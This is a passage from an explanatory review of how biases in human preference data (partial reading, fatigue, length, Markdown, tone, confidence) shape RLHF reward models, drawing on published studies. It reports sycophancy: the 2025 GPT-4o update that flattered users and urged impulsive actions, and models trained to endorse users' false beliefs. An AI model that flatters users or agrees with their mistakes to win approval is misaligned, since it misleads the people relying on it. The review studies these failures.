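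It also doesn't necessarily apply to comparisons, because a change that affects both items equally doesn't alter which one ranks higher. Suppose an annotator privately scores posts for offensiveness from 0 to 10, and in the morning she labels anything above 5 offensive. If her threshold rises to 6 by the afternoon, a post she scores at 5.5 gets a different label, but she still judges it more offensive than a post she scores at 4.

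Fatigue would affect comparisons if it changed how an annotator judged each answer. After two hours, she might stop checking facts and favor the answer that sounds more confident. Her private scores for the two answers would then shift by different amounts, and she could choose the weaker one.

### What annotators read before they choose

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, looked at the process more closely by recording how people read pairs of answers. They took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and recruited 300 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair.

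The software blurred the text except near the cursor, so annotators had to move the mouse along the lines to read. It recorded which words they uncovered, for how long and in what order. The researchers call the resulting dataset PreferRead.

Annotators often decided without reading to the end. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer, but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. Stopping early could also cause the rejection, if the annotator never reaches the useful part.

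In 54% of trials, annotators left the prompt or one of the answers and later came back to it. They re-read the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. This looks like a final check on a decision they had nearly made, although they could also have made it at that moment.

In one odd example from the paper, a user asked what flavourings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other discussed mayonnaise and its supposed use as a weapon. An annotator spent a relatively long time on the phrase about the weapon, then chose that answer. The annotator may have found the phrase funny, or may have been confused by it and chosen the answer for the condiments it listed. The mouse record gives the time spent on each phrase, but not the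 reason for the choice.

De Langis and colleagues found no evidence that annotators who disagreed with each other had read less, as might be expected if partial reading made choices careless. Annotators who agreed uncovered an average of 58% of the words for at least 160 milliseconds, compared with 57% for those who disagreed, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.683). Even careful readers would score well below 100% on this measure, because they pass quickly over words such as "the".

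Annotators who disagreed read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. Their slower reading may be a sign that the choice was hard, so a developer who discarded the fastest annotators could lose some who had easy pairs.

The result on coverage is mildly reassuring, but it concerns agreement, which can be a poor guide to quality. Two annotators who both stop halfway have read the same opening, and may agree for that reason even if the second half contains a dangerous mistake. Coverage also doesn't show why annotators stopped reading. They may stop because an answer is plainly bad, which should go with high agreement, or because they are bored, which should go with low agreement. These effects could cancel out in the average.

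De Langis and colleagues paid everyone $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and told them to read both answers carefully. A flat fee rewards finishing quickly, but the study can't isolate the fee's effect because the researchers varied neither pay nor time. The blurred screen also made reading less natural, and some people in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

Still, PreferRead gives a rough idea of how much time a comparison needs. The average item had 356 words, counting the prompt and both answers. At about a third of a second per word, that takes nearly two minutes to read. A three-minute deadline would leave about a minute for checking, and longer answers would leave less, since HH-RLHF's are short, at around 140 words each. The three-minute deadlines Bloomberg reported were for auditing answers, which may not have involved a comparison, so this only illustrates how tight such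 limits can be.

### Strain that many annotators share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, worry that strain shared by many annotators pushes their choices in one direction, a bias that more comparisons wouldn't average out. Hurry might instead only make annotators' choices more random.

They suggest that people under sustained strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, echo the user's emotion and take longer to reach practical advice. An annotator under such strain would be more likely to choose the warm reply to the person panicking about a presentation than after a quiet week.

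The strain could come from the comparisons, when prompts concern abuse or self-harm. It could also carry over from labelling violent material at other times, since many of the workers in the Kenyan survey did several kinds of task. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that public evidence doesn't show such strain carrying over into comparisons, and that most evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

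The argument for the direction of the shift relies on two ideas from psychology. People use their current feelings as information when they evaluate things, and distress can make them seek closeness and reassurance. Both ideas are reasonable, but they don't establish what an exhausted annotator would choose. Someone who has read about other people's crises all day might instead lose patience with a sympathetic opening and pick the blunt reply.

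A simple formula describes how much such a shift would matter:

share choosing the warm answer = p₀ + f · δ

Here p₀ is the share without strain, f is the fraction of choices made under strain, and δ is the change that strain produces in those choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with invented values. If 20% of choices come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warm answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. The Bradley-Terry score difference rises from 0 to about 0.12.

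That is a small change, but reinforcement learning can enlarge it. If training reaches the optimum for the reward model's scores and the KL penalty, a shift of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the blunt one by e^(0.12/β). With β at 0.1, for example, the odds more than triple. Real training may not reach that optimum, and nobody knows whether the starting shift of three points is realistic.

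Shared conditions could also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, each makes one choice, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, their choices are about as informative as those of 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the real correlation among RLHF annotators has not been measured.

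The paper makes five predictions:

- Annotators choose unconditionally validating answers more often as their total exposure to distressing material grows.
- Models trained on such choices show the validating style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
- Models trained with different groups of annotators, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts and become similar on neutral ones.
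- When a user is distressed, affected models spend more of the answer on validation and less on coping strategies or other practical help.
- On borderline prompts, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models offer more support and fewer formulaic refusals.

The hypothesis is untested. Only the first prediction concerns annotators directly, and outsiders can't test it without data that developers keep private. The other four concern trained models, which can be warm for many reasons. A company may want a warm chatbot, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge.

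The pilot study they propose wouldn't settle the matter either. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable by comparing three training stages of a version of Tülu 3. OpenAI's model GPT-4o, rather than tired human annotators, judged the newly generated comparisons used to train that version.

If developers record who made each choice and when, they could start by checking whether choices drift within a session, or whether many annotators' choices shift together after the share of distressing prompts rises. They would have to allow for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. Strain would be only one possible cause of any drift, but if choices stayed stable, the hypothesis would look much weaker.

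Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments that put annotators in neutral or stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people. Testing time limits should be easier. A developer could give the same pairs and guidelines to two randomly chosen groups, allow one group three minutes per pair and the other ten, and count how often the groups' majority choices differ.

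## What predicts the chosen answer in existing datasets

Researchers can learn more about why annotators chose certain answers by checking what the chosen answers have in common across thousands of rows of training data. A single row doesn't show the reason for a choice. If annotators choose answers with bullet points far more often than chance, they either like bullet points or like something that tends to come with them.

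Researchers have often started from a guess, such as that annotators favour long answers, and then tested it. Testing guesses finds only what somebody thought to look for. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead searched seven datasets for whatever features distinguished the answers. The datasets include HH-RLHF and votes from the comparison site Arena (previously called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena).

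### From answers to features

Movva and colleagues first turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one list from the other. The resulting 1,536 numbers represent how the two answers differ, but nobody can interpret them directly.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a set of 32 features, using only about four per pair. This limit tends to make each feature represent one recurring kind of difference, such as one answer having headings and lists. A feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if answer B does.

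For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and described the difference between the two answers in a phrase. A smaller model then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the phrase better. The researchers kept only the phrases whose marks correlated significantly with the feature's values.

Up to this point the method ignores the annotators' choices. In the last step, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each feature:

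P(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. In the example of the person panicking about a presentation, the warm reply is also twice as long as the blunt one. If annotators across the dataset choose warm replies only because they are longer, the effect appears in γ, and the β for warmth stays near zero.

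Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its answers differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer annotators choose. If both answers in every pair are warm, the choices can't show whether annotators value warmth. The developer therefore limits what the data can record by choosing which answers annotators compare. The answers in PRISM come from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. The answers in Community Alignment come from one model prompted to give answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget travel.

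### What a few features explain

The researchers compared the features with a reward model trained on the same choices. They used AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher number to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that B won, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model averaged 0.766. On average, about four active features per pair achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

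The individual figures behind that average were 93% for LMArena, 77% for PRISM and 30% for HH-RLHF. A few features, each describable in a short phrase, can reproduce nearly everything the reward model learned from LMArena votes. However, the reward model's AUC there was 0.716, so many individual votes remained unpredictable. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, where style presumably matters less.

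Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use those explanations. A language model classified 60% of 5,000 explanations as mentioning at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. This is decent support, though people are often poor at explaining their own choices.

The effects below hold length constant. Each change is the difference between how often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than its rival and how often it wins when it has less. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so a change of 19 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time and loses 40.5%. The last column converts each change to a win rate in this way.

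| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (Markdown) | +19 | 59.5% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 34.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 53.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
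| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 33% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 26% |

These phrases can predict which answer annotators choose without showing what they value. The figure for sustainability in Community Alignment seems to reflect how well the answers fit the question rather than a dislike of environmentalism, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen answer met the request by suggesting a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. A reward model trained on many such pairs could still learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability,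 even when the user asked about it.

The HH-RLHF figure of −14 for violent and illegal requests needs similar care, because annotators in the harmlessness part of that dataset picked the more harmful reply. Most of these requests probably come from that part. If so, the figure mostly records which reply annotators judged more harmful, and is weak evidence of which reply they would have wanted.

### When datasets contradict each other

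Annotators in HH-RLHF tended to reject answers that complied with violent requests, while LMArena users voted heavily against refusals. Movva and colleagues confirmed that the strongest examples of the refusal feature in LMArena were correct refusals of toxic requests, which usually lost to answers that complied. They found other conflicts when they tested the same features across datasets. For example, flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

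Developers often mix such datasets. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals of dubious requests win 34.5% of the time in LMArena and 57% in HH-RLHF, and that a developer combines equal numbers of these pairs. Refusals then win about 46% of the time, and a reward model that can't tell the sources apart learns to score them 0.17 lower than the alternatives. With three HH-RLHF pairs for every LMArena pair, refusals win 51% of the time and score slightly higher instead. Whether the reward model favours refusing therefore depends on the proportions of the mixture, and the nearly neutral preference it learns matches neither group of annotators.

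A reward model may partly distinguish the sources, because LMArena's prompts differ from HH-RLHF's. It could then score responses to prompts like LMArena's by one standard and the rest by another, which the developer probably didn't intend either.

Movva and colleagues also showed that a developer can change what a reward model learns by editing a few labels. They reversed the choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other subjects barely changed. The edit made the model more accurate on safety, but those 1,000 labels now record the researchers' judgment instead of the voters'.

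### Length

Length was one of the first surface features researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train small language models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical forum posts, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated labels. Training made the answers longer on all three datasets, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

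The researchers then compared only answers of similar length. On WebGPT, 2% of the improvement in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from longer answers. On RLCD, 27% remained, and on Stack, 53%.

The next experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, language models standing in for human annotators preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. The figures were 64% and 63% on RLCD, and 59% and 58% on Stack.

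Length-only training must have changed something besides length, so its results don't show that annotators were just counting words. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from ordinary training, and did almost as well. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, which left more descriptive answers as the easiest way to write more. The simulated annotators may also have had their own bias toward length. RLCD's labels didn't come from people, so human taste can't directly explain the length bias there.

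More comparisons would not have fixed the problem, because they would only have made the developer more certain of a wrong number. Suppose two answers are equally good and differ only in length, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry score difference should be zero, but it comes out as ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.81 with 100 comparisons, and 0.37 to 0.45 with 10,000.

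Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the gap. Suppose six in ten annotators chose the longer answer, which gives it odds of 1.5. At the optimum with β at 0.1, the model's odds of writing the longer answer grow by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that wrote it half the time before training would then write it about 98% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the correlation between reward and length, but none worked in every setting. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to reward model training worked better, cutting the correlation to 0.35 while raising accuracy slightly to 62.5%.

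Researchers have since built controls for length into both evaluation and training. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, has a length-controlled version, and a variant of DPO is designed to separate length from quality. These controls treat length as a bias to remove, which is appropriate when the extra text is padding but not when an explanation needs it.

### Agreement with the user

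The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* is poorly suited to finding flattery because it builds its features from the answers alone. Whether an answer agrees with the user also depends on what the user said.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features chosen in advance, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated views. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by endorsing a mistake. A regression on the 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. So features described in words can predict HH-RLHF's choices fairly well if they relate the answer to the question. However, GPT-4's judgment of which answer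 is more truthful may partly reflect its general opinion of which answer is better.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

The same researchers also tested people directly, using 266 prompts they wrote in which a user states a misconception. Each prompt had two answers, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so they weren't defending their own mistakes. Some who chose the agreeing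 answer had probably been convinced by it, which would make their choices factual errors rather than signs of a preference for flattery.

A more recent study suggests that much of the agreement in these datasets is deserved. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. They call this tendency weak and note that it was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

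The preference for validating answers looks weak partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally validating, and these ties shrink the margin. Among the other pairs, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and LMArena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the length example, which was enough to transform a model's behaviour. However, the margins are not adjusted for length or quality, which may explain some of the effect. Agreeing with someone who is right is also helpful, so not all validation is a fault.

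The datasets differ on claims that deserved correction, which are more informative. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin in favour of validation was 23.4 points in LMArena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment has the best results throughout, and some of this study's researchers helped build it, but the contrast with LMArena is too large to dismiss for that reason.

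Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a tilt in the choices makes a trained model more sycophantic. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so the effect they describe can't come from a shortage of data. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it, and r each answer's reward. Training changes that share by

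p(1 − p) · (M_agree − M_correct) / M

where M_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that agree, M_correct the average over the answers that don't, and M the average over all answers. If agreeing answers get higher rewards by this measure, sycophancy rises.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect of training depends on what the model knew beforehand. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correction, and β is again 0.1. A model that endorsed the false belief in half its answers before training would then endorse it in about 98%, while one that endorsed it once in a thousand answers would do so in only about 5%.

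Whether weak optimisation moves a model towards agreement or correction depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices, the difference between the two averages is the average log-odds that annotators choose agreement over correction. This can favour corrections even when annotators choose agreement more often. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, yet the corrections have the higher average score, because the tenth comparison lowers the average log-odds more than the other nine raise it. Stronger optimisation would favour the tenth correction even more, provided the model sometimes writes answers like it.

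Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. The experiment starts from finished reward models, so it can't show how much of the preference for agreement came from the people who made the choices.

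They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people may favour answers that match their own misconceptions. HH-RLHF's annotators judged answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as do LMArena's visitors.

### Unpaid users

LMArena's visitors are unpaid and ask their own questions, but they show no sign of relying less on surface features than paid annotators do. A few simple features predict their votes almost as well as a reward model can. This suggests that pay, deadlines and guidelines are not the main reason annotators choose by surface features.

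In August 2024 the site's own researchers, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove style from its rankings. LMArena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry score s to each one. They added a term for style:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ·z)

Here z contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The length difference is divided by the answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in an answer of 40 tokens than in one of 520. The score s then estimates how a model would do against other models with the same style.

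With this correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect, and Li and colleagues describe the Markdown effects as secondary. This is in some tension with *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which found a 19-point effect of Markdown at equal length. One possible reason is that the 2024 analysis by Li and colleagues also accounts for which model wrote each answer. If stronger models use more headings and lists, part of the 19-point effect is due to the models' strength rather than to Markdown.

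In 2025, Arena extended the analysis to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings after Arena accounted for tone, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Refusals also affect the rankings. When Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes against refusals and recalculated the scores of 30 models, 16 scores changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Unpaid votes may be closer than contractors' choices under guidelines to what people want at that moment, which for some people is toxic content.

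OpenAI found something similar with feedback from its own users. On 25 April 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users rate one answer at a time rather than comparing answers, but their ratings enter training in much the same way as comparisons.

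According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering one higher by 1. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on thumbs ratings, the frank answer leads by 0.2. If the weights shift to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

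Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is the best public example of user feedback contributing to a bad release, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how the model would have behaved without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

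### Perhaps the longer answer is better

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, so annotators may be choosing long, well-formatted answers because those answers are better. One Community Alignment annotator preferred a list of stops on a cycling route for the good reason that the format made the plan easier to read and understand. Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative, and Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. Their style correction could therefore penalise a model for writing out those steps.

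Votes also seem to reflect more than presentation. In a draft paper on LMArena, the economist Caoui attributes 61% of the average user's estimated welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. For coding, the share is 71%.

The objection is strong when it comes to interpreting the choices. The regression can't distinguish annotators who were impressed by headings from those who found the answer easier to use, so a 19-point advantage for Markdown doesn't show that annotators were shallow. Similarly, the figure for sustainability doesn't show that they were hostile to the environment.

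It is weaker as a defence of training on the choices because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the choice. Suppose long answers in a dataset win only because they contain more information. If length is easier to detect than information, a reward model will reward length. A language model can then write longer answers without adding information, so the correlation between the two in the original data no longer holds after training.

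How often this happens depends on whether annotators would still choose the longer or better-formatted answer if its content were no better. Existing datasets rarely contain pairs of answers that differ only in style, so researchers have to make them by rewriting an answer's style without changing its substance. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials for that reason.

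## Experiments that change how an answer sounds

Researchers have varied the confidence, length, jargon, flattery and a few other features of answers to see how people's judgments change. The hard part is keeping the rest of the answer the same.

### What goes into an overall score

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two studies with crowdworkers from Prolific. The first examined what a single overall score captures, using 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest came from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group imagined that they had sent the request to a chatbot and scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought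 important.

A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts.

People may mind factual errors more than the small effect suggests. Only the error-checkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and a scorer who didn't notice a mistake couldn't mark it down. The checkers probably missed many mistakes too, which would make the regression understate how much factual errors matter.

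The checkers also struggled to judge one quality at a time. As an attention test, Hosking and colleagues included answers a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although an answer to the wrong request is no more likely to be false. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects judgments of particular qualities.

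### Hidden instructions

The second study tested whether people miss more mistakes when an answer sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 answers, some with no special instruction and some with an instruction that the crowdworkers never saw. For the second group, they told the model either to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language.

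Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The results below leave out refusals because the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

| Version | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misrepresents the request: crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request: researchers |
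|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No tone instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers marked too few errors in every version, and they marked the fewest in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. Complex language didn't have this effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

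The researchers' percentages are based on few answers, and are consistent with 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers is 17 percentage points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, but by a rough calculation the margin of error is about 15 points. Crowdworkers therefore probably miss more errors in assertive answers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Hosking and colleagues also concede that they weren't strictly unbiased judges, since they were testing their own hypothesis.

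The crowdworkers may have missed so much partly because they worked quickly. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. A typical crowdworker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error, which left little time to look anything up.

A separate group rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations have the same weakness as the dataset statistics, because good answers may come across as assertive. Comparing the versions is more informative. The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious answers scored lowest, so caution seems to have lowered scores more than assertiveness raised them.

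The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, the model Command 52B normally gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, it said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. Anyone who wanted sloe gin would score that answer lower, however they felt about its tone. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which may explain why the researchers found fewer factual errors in them.

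### Annotators and expressed doubt

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same pattern in four datasets used to train a public reward model, including WebGPT and HH-RLHF. They searched the answers for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, annotators did not favour certainty. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and expressions of doubt in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. When the two texts in a pair differed, annotators chose plain statements 9% more often than statements with added certainty, and doubtful statements 9% less often than plain ones. Annotators therefore seem to prefer an answer that simply states its claim to one that announces confidence or expresses doubt.

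People may hear a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. They chose to rely on replies that opened with "It's..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies whose opening claimed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

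The reward model trained on these datasets reacted much more strongly than the annotators did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, again paired with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, certain ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings corresponds to people choosing the plain one more than 99% of the time, whereas the preference in the data was slight. Because the replies were incomplete, the reward model may have been scoring text unlike anything in its training data.

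The slight preference in the datasets isn't causal evidence either, because the answers that expressed doubt may have been worse. A cleaner experiment would change only how confident an answer sounds. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) did this by having a language model rewrite a neutral answer with phrases such as "Undoubtedly" or "I'm not sure", while keeping the content and level of detail the same. But the study measured changes in people's beliefs, not which answer they would choose.

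### Editing one feature at a time

A rewrite meant to change one feature often changes others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to change. If researchers compare an original that has typos with a more cheerful rewrite, some of the apparent effect of cheerfulness may come from better spelling.

The researchers' solution is to have the model rewrite the answer twice. It first makes the answer more cheerful, then rewrites that version to make it less cheerful again. The researchers compare the two rewrites and ignore the original. The model corrects the spelling in both rewrites, so spelling can't explain a difference between them. Rewriting twice removes only the side effects that occur equally in both directions. If the model adds technical terms whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever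 it shortens one, the comparison still mixes the effect of length with the effect of jargon.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

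People chose the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. People chose the answer with more jargon in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%. The human percentages match 30 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 91 for jargon, after ties and split votes are removed. The samples are small, but both human percentages are clearly below half.

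People don't seem to want extra length for its own sake, although longer answers often win in existing datasets. This supports the view that annotators often choose long answers because they contain more information. The results for jargon are similar. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none, but when the researchers varied jargon on purpose, people usually rejected it. Perhaps answers with jargon in ordinary data also tend to be more expert.

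When answers differed in their use of lists, people preferred the more structured version about as often as the reward models did, roughly nine times in ten. The answers were to short questions, where lists may well be easier to use. People split about evenly between flattering and neutral versions, and the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three commercial language models to compare the same answers, and these models chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with such models to avoid people's liking for flattery could make flattery worse.

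The human results warrant caution. Participants had to justify each choice in writing, and the researchers warned that they would reject careless work, so participants may have read more closely than typical annotators. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise. The edits also didn't always isolate the feature being tested. In one example, the short answer said that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version recommended 30 minutes a day, but it also introduced "muscular fortification" and cortisol. Someone who rejected it may have been reacting to the stilted wording rather than the length.

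None of the five features was confidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited confidence directly, but tested only reward models. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", followed by the same answer. They argue that a reward model capable of judging the question should rank the four possibilities like this:

correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

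A hedge can reasonably lower a correct answer's score a little, but it should raise a wrong answer's score. All five reward models in the study instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

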